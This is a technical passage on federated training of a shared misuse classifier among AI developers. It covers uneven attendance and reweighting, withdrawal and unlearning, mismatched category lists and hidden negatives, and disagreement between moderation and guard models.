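They constructed two smooth losses for which no such constants exist, even though Γ is at most one half. Their proof instead bounds gradient differences by the current excess loss plus Γ, which is finite whenever the losses are smooth and bounded below.

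Their bound on the squared gradient has a leading sampling term proportional to √((N − K)/((N − 1)KT)), where K of the N developers take part in each round and T is now the number of rounds. With five developers, this is 0.25/√T when four are present and 0.61/√T when two are. The term does not depend on the number of local steps, E. In an earlier analysis, the corresponding term grew with √E, so ten local steps made it about three times as large. Wang and colleagues also ran FedAvg on 40 clients with simple one-parameter losses. On the most varied set, the loss ended 0.0045 above its minimum with four clients per round and 0.0003 above it with all 40.

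Both results assume that the coordinator draws the participants uniformly at random. This is reasonable when a coordinator chooses from a large pool of phones, but AI developers would decide for themselves whether to take part, and some would take part more often than others.

### Unequal attendance

Suppose three developers have equal weight in F. A coding developer takes part in every round, a chat developer in half of them and a search developer in a quarter, each independently of the others. The trained classifier depends on how the coordinator handles absences.

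It can keep every developer's weight at one third and count a missing update as zero. Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, showed that training then minimises

Σ rₖuₖFₖ(w) / Σ rₖuₖ

Here rₖ is the probability that developer k participates, and uₖ is a constant multiplier on its updates. If the multipliers are equal, the weights depend only on participation and are 0.57 for the coding developer, 0.29 for the chat developer and 0.14 for the search developer.

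The coordinator can also renormalise by averaging over only the developers who are present. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2025) derives the weights for this case. A developer's weight is the sum of q(S)/|S| over all groups S that include it, where q(S) is the probability that exactly the developers in S are present and |S| is the number of developers in S.

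| Who attends | Probability | Share of each developer present |
|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 0.375 | 1 |
| Coding and chat | 0.375 | 1/2 |
| Coding and search | 0.125 | 1/2 |
| All three | 0.125 | 1/3 |

The sums are about 0.67 for the coding developer, 0.23 for the chat developer and 0.10 for the search developer. The coding developer gains even more than with constant weights, because it trains alone in three out of eight rounds and its copy then becomes the shared model.

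Renormalising can distort the weights even when absence is uniformly random. *FedShuffle* (Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three clients that hold one, two and three data points. Two of the clients take part in each round. Their weights should be 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, but renormalising gives 0.19, 0.36 and 0.45. The client with the most data loses influence because, in rounds without it, renormalising scales the two smaller clients up to a total weight of 1, although together they hold only half the data. Horvath and colleagues note that renormalising was the default in TensorFlow Federated, a widely used software library.

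Absences can have a large effect on a classifier. In the two-developer example with one local step per round, the model reaches the optimum of 0.80 if both developers attend every round. If the chat developer attends only half the rounds, the model settles around 0.67 with constant weights and around 0.57 with renormalised weights. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which two clients have optima at 0 and 100 and the best shared value is 50. If the client at 0 attends 90% of rounds and the other attends 10%, averaging only the clients present leaves the model at about 6.

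*FedeRage* (2026) reports the same pattern for a classifier trained by five clients, three of which participated with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05. FedAvg fitted the frequent clients too closely and the rare ones poorly.

### Correcting for attendance

If the coordinator knows the attendance rates, it can multiply each developer's update by uₖ = 1/rₖ. These inverse-probability weights are 1 for the coding developer, 2 for the chat developer and 4 for the search developer. The product rₖuₖ is then 1 for every developer, so training minimises the objective the three agreed on.

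The weights increase variance, because a developer that rarely participates has a very large effect when it does. In the two-developer example with ten local steps and η = 0.1, suppose the chat developer joins one round in four with a multiplier of 4. Starting from 0.60, the model moves to 0.40 in a round without that developer and to 1.20 in a round with it. The average over rounds is still 0.60, as with full participation, but 1.20 is higher than either developer would want. The weights also don't correct client drift, which is why the average is 0.60 and not 0.80.

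In Wang and Ji's bound, the variance term depends on the average of rₖuₖ² over all developers. With inverse-probability weights, this is the average of 1/rₖ, which is 2.33 for the three developers and would be 1 if they all attended every round. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to this average. If the search developer attended only one round in 20, the average would be 7.67.

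Often nobody knows the participation rates in advance, so Wang and Ji proposed FedAU, which estimates them during training. Each client multiplies its updates by a running average of the number of rounds from one of its appearances to the next. A client that appears every fourth round on average therefore multiplies its updates by about four. A single long gap early in training could make this estimate far too large, so FedAU cuts gaps off at a maximum length and starts counting again.

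A short cutoff keeps the multipliers steady but makes them too small for clients that rarely attend. In Wang and Ji's bound, the resulting error is at most of order (1 − r)^(2M), where r is the fraction of rounds the client attends and M is the cutoff. For a client that attends 5% of rounds, the expression is 0.36 with a cutoff of 10 and 0.006 with a cutoff of 50. Each client applies the multiplier before sending its update, so the method also works with secure aggregation, in which the coordinator sees only the sum of the updates.

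Wang and Ji tested FedAU on image classification with 250 clients, making how often each client participated depend on the classes it held. They compared it with averaging only the participating clients' updates, with weighting updates by the inverse of each client's true participation rate, and with two methods that reuse each absent client's last update (FedVarp and MIFA). CINIC-10, like CIFAR-10, contains small images in ten classes. The table gives test accuracy when clients participated independently in each round and when they followed a repeating cycle.

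| Method | CIFAR-10, independent | CIFAR-10, cyclic | CINIC-10, independent | CINIC-10, cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging those present | 74.1% | 73.3% | 56.6% | 55.0% |
| FedAU, cutoff 50 | 77.3% | 76.6% | 62.7% | 60.9% |
| True attendance rates | 77.0% | 76.1% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| FedVarp | 77.9% | 75.3% | 62.0% | 58.5% |
| MIFA | 77.5% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 50.2% |

FedAU did slightly better than using the true rates because it relies on each client's actual attendance. A client with a 2% rate attends 200 of 10,000 rounds on average, but it could easily attend 170 or 230, and the right multiplier changes with that number. Storing old updates worked well when attendance was independent and badly when it was cyclic. Wang and Ji attribute the poor result to stored updates going out of date during long absences.

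These experiments ran for 2,000 to 20,000 rounds, but a group of AI developers would have much shorter attendance records. In a 30-round run, a developer with a 25% participation rate will probably attend between three and 12 rounds, so the right multiplier could be anything from 2.5 to 10, and the developers won't know the right value until the run is nearly over. It may be simpler for them to agree on a schedule and postpone a round when one of them can't attend.

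Reweighting cannot make up for a developer that never takes part in training. Inverse-probability weighting would require dividing by zero, and FedAU would multiply an update of zero by the cutoff, so the developer would still contribute nothing. Wang and Ji also cite a proof that if each client takes part only once, no algorithm can reach the optimum of the original objective unless the clients share additional information.

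### Absences that coincide or last

The calculations so far assumed that developers miss rounds independently. But two developers that use the same cloud provider, or answer to the same regulator, may drop out together. If the coding developer attends every round and the chat and search developers each attend half, Rahimi and Kalogerias's formula gives different weights depending on whether the chat and search developers miss the same rounds.

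| Chat and search developers attend | Coding | Chat | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same round | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independently | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Always in the same round | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If the multipliers are constant and missing updates count as zero, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 in all three cases. The coordinator can then correct the weights using only each developer's attendance rate, which is a good reason to avoid renormalising.

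Rahimi and Kalogerias proved that averaging over whichever developers are present converges for any such pattern of joint attendance, as long as attendance is independent from round to round. They call the method agnostic FedAvg because the coordinator knows nothing about the attendance probabilities. For convex losses, the excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But this loss uses the weights from the formula, and Rahimi and Kalogerias argue that it makes little sense to choose other weights and expect agnostic FedAvg to optimize for them. Developers that have negotiated their weights are unlikely to accept this, because the method converges to the optimum of an objective that none of them chose.

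Simultaneous absences do the most damage when the absent clients hold similar data. *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (2026) examines outages that remove whole groups of devices at once. Some classes then remain under-represented, even if the coordinator weights clients in proportion to their data.

Absences can also be correlated over time, since a developer that is away this week will often be away next week too. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models attendance as a Markov chain, in which the chance of attending depends on who attended in the last few rounds. It proves that ordinary FedAvg then has an unavoidable bias term, proportional to the squared distance between the clients' long-run shares of attendance and equal shares.

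Researchers have studied a minimum wait between a developer's training rounds as one remedy for unequal participation. Suppose one of three developers trains in each round, and the coordinator picks them with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Without a wait, their long-run shares of the rounds are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If no developer may train twice in a row, the shares become 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21. If each developer must sit out two rounds after training, the three take turns and the shares are equal. The rule only helps if developers are available when their turn comes.

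For other cases, Sun and colleagues let each client count its own appearances and scale its local steps accordingly, much as in FedAU, and proved that this removes the bias. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the chain's mixing time, the number of rounds after which it no longer matters who attended at the start. Absences of many months make the mixing time very long, so the guarantee is of little use for a short training run.

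While a developer is absent, the model gradually loses what it learned from that developer's logs. In the earlier example, one of six developers held all the romance-fraud cases, and the weight on typical fraud wording settled at 0.58. If that developer leaves, the other five shrink the weight by almost 10% per round, because they see the wording only in harmless chats. The weight halves after seven rounds and falls to 0.21 after ten. When the developer returns, one round raises it to 0.28 and a second to 0.34. A developer that attends only the first half of a run has the same attendance rate as one that attends every other round, but the final model retains much less from the first-half developer. A larger multiplier in the early rounds would not fix this.

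The second example in *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* shows a similar result. It divides a collection of house-number photographs very unevenly among 100 clients, whose availability rises and falls in a 20-round cycle. FedAvg's accuracy is lower when the swings in availability are larger.

### Experiments with a handful of organisations

Most research on absence simulates hundreds of phones. In *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality*, Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2026) used four, six or eight participants, which is closer to the size of a group of AI developers. They trained models for 30 rounds of FedAvg, with one participant present only for the first two rounds, two in the middle, the last two, or both the first two and the last two.

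The data were small photographs, census records, forest surveys and the output of solar power stations. Some splits were moderately uneven, and in others some participants held classes that nobody else had. For classification, Stricker and colleagues measured quality by the macro F1 score. It combines missed items and false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

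On the photographs, the model improved whenever the participant took part and then got worse. Their earlier study, *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025), used four to ten participants and 20 rounds. The gain from two rounds of participation disappeared within a few rounds, so returning for the last two rounds helped more than taking part in only the first two. In the 2026 study, taking part at both the start and the end helped even more, though the model did not catch up with one trained without any absence.

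On one uneven split of the census records, however, a late return made the model worse. The returning participant had by far the most data, mostly of one class, and Stricker and colleagues think this caused the decline. When only one participant had a class, the timing of its attendance hardly mattered. A developer with the only romance-fraud logs would be closest to this case, so the group should not count on a brief return to restore performance on such a category.

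A participant's absence can also raise the shared model's test score. Each participant tested the model on its own held-out data, and the coordinator combined the results. Without the absent participant's data, the model scored better than it did on all participants' data, and the gap was largest when the participants' classes differed most. In one of the 2025 experiments, on photographs in 100 classes, the absence reduced the test set from 4,311 pictures to 1,850, but the scores changed little because every class was still represented.

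Suppose six developers have equally large test sets, and a misuse classifier detects 90% of the misuse at five of them but only 30% at the sixth. The average is 80%. If the sixth developer is absent, the reported average rises to 90%, although the classifier has not improved. A coordinator that releases the classifier once its score passes a threshold, or stops training when the score levels off, could then do so at the wrong time. The coordinator should report each developer's result separately and mark the missing ones. Developers could also promise to keep testing the classifier in rounds when they can't train it, since testing requires them to send only a few counts.

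An absent participant may still want to use the finished model. Stricker and colleagues found that the model performed significantly worse on that participant's data than it would have if everyone had taken part. Additional participants narrowed the gap if their data resembled the absent participant's, but could widen it if they brought new classes. A developer with unusual customers therefore stands to lose the most by missing rounds, and a larger group may not protect it.

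Researchers calculated Shapley values to predict whose absence would hurt the model most. A Shapley value measures how much a participant improves the model, averaged over the different combinations of other participants it could join. The values identified participants with very different data but did not reliably rank the rest. In one experiment, the model was best when the participant with the lowest values was missing. The method also requires the coordinator to hold a test set, and developers could perhaps supply only invented prompts for it.

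These experiments didn't use language models or text, and only one participant was absent at a time. Stricker and colleagues considered technical failures such as crashes, software bugs and broken connections. Forgetting and misleadingly good test results would probably occur with text too, but they could take quite a different number of rounds to appear, especially in a large pretrained model whose parameters change little.

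### Why a developer's absence is seldom random

A developer's reasons for being absent often affect its data. A legal hold obliges a company to preserve records that may matter in a court case, and its lawyers may forbid any other use of them until the hold ends. If the case is about fraud, these will be the fraud logs. A security incident may lead a developer to cut its outside connections just when its logs contain a new kind of attack. After a policy change, a developer may have to relabel its old conversations before it can train on them. A developer may also stay out for strategic reasons or withdraw altogether.

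Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that they are missing depends on their unseen values. *FLOSS* (2025), which deals with device users who opt out of federated training, notes that unbiased conclusions are then impossible without further assumptions. It assumes that users' data affect their willingness to share only through their satisfaction with the model, which an app can ask about. Developers' reasons for being absent are too varied for one such question to cover, but a developer could state its reason for each absence, so that the coordinator knows which absences it can treat as random.

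Inverse-probability weights do not correct the bias that arises when a developer's absences coincide with changes in its data. Suppose fraud makes up 0.1% of a developer's conversations in three weeks out of four and 2% in the fourth, when a fraud campaign is running and the developer's engineers are too busy to train. Its attendance rate is 75%, so the coordinator multiplies its updates by 1.33. But these updates all come from weeks with 0.1% fraud, while the true average is almost 0.6%. If the developer keeps its logs, it can include the missed week in a later round. If it deletes them after a short period, or a legal hold blocks their use, the shared classifier never trains on those examples.

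A developer may join every round but leave out its biology logs on legal advice. The coordinator then counts it as fully present, and no attendance weight will make up for the missing category. To detect the gap, the coordinator would need developers to report how many examples of each category they used in a round, which reveals something about their business.

### After a developer withdraws

When a developer withdraws, the others can no longer train the shared model on its logs, but their influence remains in the model and in every copy the others have installed. If the others continue training, the model will gradually forget some of what it learned from those logs; otherwise it will not change. The departing developer may accept either outcome or demand that the group remove its contribution.

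Federated unlearning aims to remove a departed developer's influence from the model. *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026) describes the ideal result as a model trained from the start on the remaining data, with participation and weights adjusted to the smaller group. Five or ten companies could probably retrain a classifier this way if the remaining developers still have their old logs. The retrained model would also change some decisions at every developer that uses it.

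Other methods try to approximate retraining using fewer resources. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) notes that the coordinator can help remove a client by storing the updates from every round. This conflicts with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the coordinator.

Subtracting the departing developer's stored updates does not work, because the other developers' updates depended on them. In the six-developer example, the weight on romance-fraud wording starts at zero and reaches 0.57 after 20 rounds. Updates from the developer with the fraud cases raised it by 1.25, and updates from the other five lowered it by 0.68. Retraining without that developer would leave the weight at zero, but subtracting the 1.25 leaves it at −0.68, so the classifier would treat typical fraud wording as evidence against misuse.

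In *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) also stress that a client's influence depends on when it took part, because contributions in certain critical periods of training can have large and lasting effects. Their method keeps a short summary of each client's past updates. After a client withdraws, the method retrains the shared model for a few rounds using only the remaining clients whose updates were useful to the model but had little to do with the departing client's. Many clients will qualify when there are hundreds, but a group of five developers may have no client that meets both conditions.

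Even perfect removal of a departing developer's contribution harms the developers that stay, because the model loses what it learned about any category that only the departing developer had examples of. The right to erasure in European data protection law belongs to individuals, so a company that wants its contribution removed would have to rely on its contract with the others. The developers should therefore agree in that contract, before the first training round, whether one that leaves can make the others give up what the model has learned from its logs.

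## Training one classifier when developers use different categories

FedAvg requires every developer's model to have the same outputs, but developers write their own label sets. Suppose developer A sorts conversations into benign, fraud and cyberattack, while developer B has only benign and fraud. B may lack a cyberattack category because it never receives such prompts, or because its reviewers file them under another label. Developers may also divide a category differently, so that one has phishing, romance fraud and investment fraud where another has only fraud. Some may want to keep their lists secret, since a category's name can show competitors what kind of attack a developer has found.

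### Averaging each category over the developers that have it

In a typical classifier, the encoder turns a conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x), and the head has one list of weights θ_y for each category y. A function called softmax converts the results into scores that add up to 1:

p(y | x) = exp(θ_y · φ(x)) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of exp(θ_y · φ(x)) over all categories.

*Federated Learning with Heterogeneous and Private Label Sets* (Breitholtz, Listo Zec and Johansson, 2025) adapts FedAvg to clients that hide their categories from one another.

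1. The coordinator sends every client the whole encoder, but only the head weights for that client's own categories.
2. Each client trains both parts on its own data, with a softmax over its own categories.
3. The coordinator averages the encoders of all clients, weighted by how much data each has.
4. For each category, the coordinator averages the head weights of only the clients that have it, again weighted by data.

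If developer A has a cyberattack category and developer B doesn't, the head weights for that category come from A alone. Developers without a category therefore can't dilute its weights, although they still influence the encoder. The coordinator has to know which categories each developer uses.

The method relies on an assumption called subset consistency. Let Yₖ be client k's label set. For every client and every input,

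pₖ(y | x, y ∈ Yₖ) = p(y | x, y ∈ Yₖ)

In other words, if the correct label is one that the client uses, the client's label probabilities match those of an ideal classifier with the full list. Client k's probability for a category in Yₖ is then the full classifier's probability, divided by the total for all categories in Yₖ:

pₖ(y | x) = [exp(θ_y · φ(x)) / Z(x)] / [Σ exp(θ_y′ · φ(x)) / Z(x)]

where the sum runs over the categories y′ in Yₖ. Z(x) appears above and below the line, so it cancels. The result is a softmax over the client's own categories, with the same θ_y as in the full classifier. The best fraud weights are therefore the same for A and B, and averaging two good estimates of them gives another good estimate. This also requires one encoder that suits every client.

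Perfect client classifiers can be combined into a perfect full classifier only if their category lists overlap as well as jointly cover all categories. Breitholtz and colleagues state that joint coverage is enough. Suppose one client has only fraud and harassment, another has only malware and biological weapons, and each gives a prompt 0.5 for both of its categories. The full scores could be 0.25 each, or 0.45 each for fraud and harassment and 0.05 each for malware and biological weapons, because neither client's classifier covers both fraud and malware. For misuse classifiers, the benign category could provide the overlap if developers define it the same way.

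### How much accuracy depends on shared categories

Breitholtz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes. Each client got a random set of two to ten labels and 2,000 images, so clients with fewer labels did not have less data. Accuracy still fell substantially for every method as clients held fewer labels. The adapted versions of FedAvg and FedProx did about as well with private label sets as the standard versions did with public ones. All clients in a run had the same number of labels, which may have improved the results.

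They also let the coordinator retrain the head after each round on 5,000 or 6,000 unlabelled images, so that its scores agreed better with the clients' predictions. With private label sets, this improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but made it more variable, and it did not help on Fashion-MNIST. AI developers could use invented prompts for this step. One of the two loss functions the paper tests pushes a category's score towards zero if no participating client has that category, which would be a problem when developers miss rounds.

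Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity for Label-Scarce Diatom Classification*, examined which differences between clients' label sets reduce accuracy most. Four clients classified microscope images of algae into 36 categories. Accuracy was 82.5% when each category appeared at an average of 3.5 clients, and 67.8% when the average was 1.5. Each client had 50 labelled images per category, so categories shared by fewer clients also had fewer images in total, which probably explains part of the drop. Giving some clients more categories than others changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. Even in the hardest case, the shared model was far more accurate than the clients' separate models, which reached 11% to 34% on all 36 categories.

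Tan and colleagues recovered up to 3.3 points by dividing each category's weight in the loss by the number of clients that have it. This requires every client to upload its list of categories, and the coordinator sends the resulting weights to all clients. A developer that receives a weight of one third for phishing learns that three developers have that category.

Ordinary averaging fails when the clients' categories don't overlap at all. In *FederatedFactory*, Moleri, Internò and colleagues (2026) gave each client a single CIFAR-10 class and obtained 11.4% accuracy, against 10% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 90.6% when the clients instead exchanged models that generate images of their class, and the coordinator used these models to build a training set. This approach is a poor fit for misuse logs because a model that generates realistic conversations may reproduce parts of the real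 ones.

### Attacks filed under benign

All these experiments used images, and the private-label method assumed that a client without a label has no examples of it. This assumption will often be false for misuse logs. B's users may well send prompts that A would call cyberattacks. The hidden-negative problem arises when B's reviewers, who have no such label, file these prompts as harmless.

Suppose A's classifier scores a prompt benign 0.1, fraud 0.2 and cyberattack 0.7. If B were subset-consistent, it would drop the cyberattack score and rescale the other two to benign 1/3 and fraud 2/3. But if B labels cyberattack prompts benign, its labels correspond to benign 0.8 and fraud 0.2. The ratio of fraud to benign is then 2 to 1 at A and 1 to 4 at B. The coordinator could look for such differences by having developers score the same invented prompts and comparing the ratios.

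The damage depends on how the developers train the head. The table shows where the shared scores for this prompt would settle if A and B had equal weight, kept the encoder fixed and took one local step per round.

| How B trains | Benign | Fraud | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently with A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Files attacks under benign, one head with all categories | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
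| Files attacks under benign, head weights averaged by category | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Files attacks under benign, but loss adds benign and cyberattack | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

If all categories share a single head, B trains directly against A's cyberattack category and halves its score. With five developers like B, that score would fall to 0.12. Averaging by category protects the cyberattack weights, because B never receives them. But B still changes the benign and fraud weights that it shares with A, so the fraud score drops by more than half. If the developers also train the encoder, B's labels will make its representations of attacks and harmless prompts more similar, which also harms the cyberattack score.

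### Training without false negatives

The last row of the table uses the marginal loss, a method from medical imaging, where hospitals that outline different organs face the same problem. A hospital that labels only kidneys treats the liver as background. In *Conditional Distillation for Federated Learning with Partially Labeled Data* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), each client adds up the model's probabilities for background and for all organs it does not label, and compares only the total with its own labels. In the example, the probabilities for benign and cyberattack add up to 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. This matches B's labels, so B has no reason to change the model.

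However, B can't use the marginal loss to teach the model which of its prompts really are harmless. Wang and colleagues' full method, ConDistFL, therefore adds a second loss, in which the current shared model acts as a teacher. If the prompt isn't fraud, the shared model splits the remaining probability into 1/8 benign and 7/8 cyberattack, and B trains its copy to keep that split. Wang and colleagues measured how well predicted outlines overlapped the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. On chest X-rays, including structures that a client had not labelled in training, FedAvg with the marginal loss scored 0.828 and ConDistFL scored 0.949. The difference on abdominal scans was much smaller, 0.809 against 0.824. B's copy can also learn the shared model's mistakes. The method also requires B to have the weights for A's category, and B could run them on its own prompts to work out what the category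 means.

Another option is to replace the softmax with a separate yes/no output for each kind of misuse. A conversation can then be both fraud and a cyberattack, and it counts as benign if every output is low. Each developer applies a mask, which leaves the outputs for categories it does not label out of its loss:

Loss = −Σ [y_c log g_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − g_c)]

Here g_c is the model's score for category c, and y_c is 1 if the conversation belongs to c and 0 if it doesn't. The sum covers only the developer's own categories, so B trains the fraud output but not the cyberattack output. Without the mask, B would label its hidden attacks as 0 for cyberattack and again lower that score from 0.70 to 0.35.

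A mask suits misuse detection well, but it also discards useful evidence. Most of B's traffic is harmless, but the mask prevents the cyberattack output from being trained on any of it. If B later switches that output on, it may flag many harmless requests. The coordinator can also work out a developer's list of categories by checking which output weights the developer's updates never change, unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

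Positive-unlabelled learning makes some use of the discarded data. B treats its fraud cases as labelled and everything else as an unlabelled mixture. Let π be the share of fraud in that mixture, and let L be the average loss when the correct answer is "not fraud". Then

(1 − π) · L(non-fraud) = L(mixture) − π · L(fraud)

B can calculate the right-hand side without any confirmed harmless prompts, provided it knows π and its labelled fraud resembles the fraud in the mixture. *Federated Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to several hidden categories. In its method, FedPU, the model learns from B's unlabelled data to put prompts somewhere among the categories B does not label, and learns from other clients' labelled examples to tell those categories apart.

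They tested FedPU on images where clients labelled only some classes, and only half of the examples in those classes.

| Test | Labelled data only | FedPU | All data labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 clients with one class each | 37.1% | 84.2% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 clients with two classes each | 65.5% | 76.8% | 81.1% |

These classes were equally common. In another CIFAR-10 test, assuming that each made up 5% of the data instead of the true 10% lowered the score by only about one point. Misuse categories may make up one conversation in 500 or in 50,000, and B has no good way to estimate the share of a category it does not label. FedPU also assumes that each category looks the same at every client, which covariate shift would violate. Developers would have to reveal how common each kind of misuse is, and each developer's loss contains terms that depend on which categories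 the others label.

If B really has no cyberattack prompts, the problem is milder. When the classifier's head includes all categories, training on B's examples pushes the cyberattack weights away from B's traffic, and there are no cyberattack examples to pull them back. In *MAP*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on eight of ten classes and found that the weights for the two missing classes became almost identical after one pass over the data. Training on data from a developer with neither cyberattack nor biological-weapons prompts could do the same to the weights for those two categories.

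FedRS reduces this effect with a restricted softmax. Before applying the softmax, the client multiplies the score θ_y · φ(x) for each missing category by a number α between 0 and 1, which reduces how much training changes that category's weights. With α = 1 this is the normal softmax, and with α = 0 the missing category's weights do not change. Across eight combinations of image data and network, FedRS averaged 66.6% accuracy, against 64.0% for FedAvg. SCAFFOLD, which has no special treatment for missing categories, also averaged 66.6%.

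FedRS would do little about hidden negatives. It would slow the damage to the cyberattack weights, but B would still train the benign weights and the encoder to treat attacks as harmless. FedRS also requires every developer to know the full list of categories, so it cannot be used when lists are secret.

B could also remove the hidden negatives by having an AI model check its benign conversations against A's definition of a cyberattack. This seems the most direct solution if B still has the logs, but A has to disclose its definition, and B has to pay for relabelling each time another developer adds a category.

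### Combining coarse and fine categories

If one developer's category contains several of another's, the developers can train on the finer list and add the finer scores to get the broader category's score. Suppose the shared classifier gives a prompt phishing 0.5, romance fraud 0.2 and benign 0.3. For a developer with only one fraud category, these scores become fraud 0.7 and benign 0.3. When that developer labels the prompt as fraud, training raises the total for phishing and romance fraud without favouring either.

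Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *FedMT*, do this with a correspondence matrix M. Each entry is the probability that an item with fine label k receives coarse label j:

Mⱼₖ = P(coarse label j | fine label k)

The client multiplies the classifier's scores f(x) by M and computes its loss on the result. The categories need not be nested. If a developer files 60% of account takeovers under fraud and the rest under cyberattack, the entries of M for account takeovers are 0.6 for fraud and 0.4 for cyberattack.

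Developers that know how their categories correspond can write M down. Otherwise, each client can use the current shared model to predict fine labels for its data, keep the confident predictions and count how often each predicted label occurs with each of its own labels. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 fine classes in 20 coarse groups. Ten clients had only coarse labels, and the coordinator had a few images with fine labels. For comparison, FedRep shares the encoder and trains separate heads for the two sets of labels.

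| Images per fine class at the coordinator | Coordinator's data alone | FedRep | FedMT, M estimated | FedMT, M known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.8% | 43.4% | 46.4% | 57.1% |
| 25 | 29.6% | 54.8% | 66.0% | 66.7% |

In a test on skin diseases where M was unknown and only 5% of the training images had fine labels, FedMT reached 52%, against 46% for the best alternative. Coarse labels can therefore be quite useful, but someone must still supply some fine ones. When there are very few fine labels, agreeing on M in advance is also worthwhile, though it requires developers to disclose how they define their categories.

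FedMT assumes that the coarse label depends only on the fine label and not on the item. Developers' labels could easily violate this assumption. A reviewer may file phishing under fraud when the message is a request for money and under cyberattack when it targets a company's network. M would contain only the average split between the two, and the classifier would learn the wrong label for many prompts. Splitting phishing into two fine categories would fix this case but make the list of categories longer.

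### Using category names, and the price of secrecy

Developers may also use different names for much the same thing, such as "phishing" and "credential theft". *Navigating Alignment for Non-identical Client Class Sets* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents FedAlign, which matches categories by the meaning of their names. One encoder turns a conversation into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each category name. The classifier scores the conversation for each category by how well the two lists match. Names with similar meanings start with similar numbers, even if no developer uses both.

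FedAlign also adds labels for categories that a client does not use. The client labels the items closest to a category's numeric representation as positive and the most distant ones as negative, which could recover some of the harmless examples that a mask leaves out.

Two of the tests used text. In one, ten clients assigned 50 medical codes to clinical notes, with a separate yes/no output for each code. No two clients labelled the same code. In the other, eight clients sorted news articles into eight topics, and each client labelled three of the topics. The scores below are macro F1, in per cent.

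| Method | Medical codes | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 35.0 | 78.5 |
| SCAFFOLD | 33.6 | 82.8 |
| FedRS, better of two settings | 35.4 | 80.1 |
| FedPU | 33.2 | 83.1 |
| FedAlign | 38.0 | 83.8 |

FedRS and FedPU hardly helped with the medical codes because both depend on categories competing for one label. When each category has its own yes/no output, training on other categories doesn't lower a missing category's score, so these methods have nothing to correct. FedAlign's advantage on the medical codes came mostly from the category names, and it scored 34.9 without them. On the news topics it still scored 82.4 without names, so the added labels mattered more there. The improvements are modest, and categories with the same name may still have different definitions.

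FedAlign cannot work if developers keep their category names secret. The private-label method still works, but B never receives the cyberattack weights, so it gets only a better encoder and cannot detect cyberattacks as a separate category. For example, a developer that receives the biology requests a competitor has refused would get no biology detector from that competitor unless both agreed to share the category. Developers could share most categories and keep only a few sensitive ones private.

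Adding a category later can also change existing decisions. If B moves from its own list to the joint one, a consistent softmax classifier lowers the example prompt's fraud score from 0.67 to 0.20, because most of the probability now goes to cyberattack. With a fraud threshold of 0.5, B would stop blocking the prompt as fraud and would let it through unless B also acted on the cyberattack score. Separate yes/no outputs avoid this because adding one takes no probability from the others, although their scores can still change if the developers retrain the encoder.

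## When developers label the same prompt differently

Two developers can use the same list of categories and still give the same prompt opposite labels. A shared classifier then learns a score between the two, which depends on which developers took part and how often each sees such prompts. Better training can't fix this, because no single score matches both labels. A detailed written definition that everyone applies can remove much of the disagreement, though some remains on borderline prompts.

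### How often moderation systems disagree

Developers keep their labelled logs private, so the evidence comes from moderation systems that outsiders can test. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared how seven systems score hate speech. They generated more than 1.3 million English sentences, each combining one of 125 groups with a hateful, neutral or friendly phrase. Many of the hateful sentences also included a call to action. On the hateful sentences, the mean score ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation endpoint. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2.

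Part of this spread comes from different scales. Mistral's endpoint flags a sentence when its score exceeds 0.629, and OpenAI's appears to use a threshold of about 0.40. But scale cannot explain why friendly sentences about white nationalists scored above 0.99 with Mistral's endpoint and 0.02 with OpenAI's. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that Mistral's system responds mainly to the group a sentence mentions, and OpenAI's to the wording and tone. They deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so each model applied its own.

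Another comparison used guard models, which are classifiers that screen a chatbot's prompts and replies. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three of them on 308,308 sentences from the web. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge, which researchers released with a safety benchmark, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Meta's Llama Guard had a kappa of 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. When flags are rare, a middling kappa can leave a lot of disagreement about which prompts to flag. If two systems each flag 10% of prompts, they would agree on 82% of prompts by chance. A kappa of 0.5 then means they agree on 91%, but each system does not flag 45% of the prompts that the other flags.

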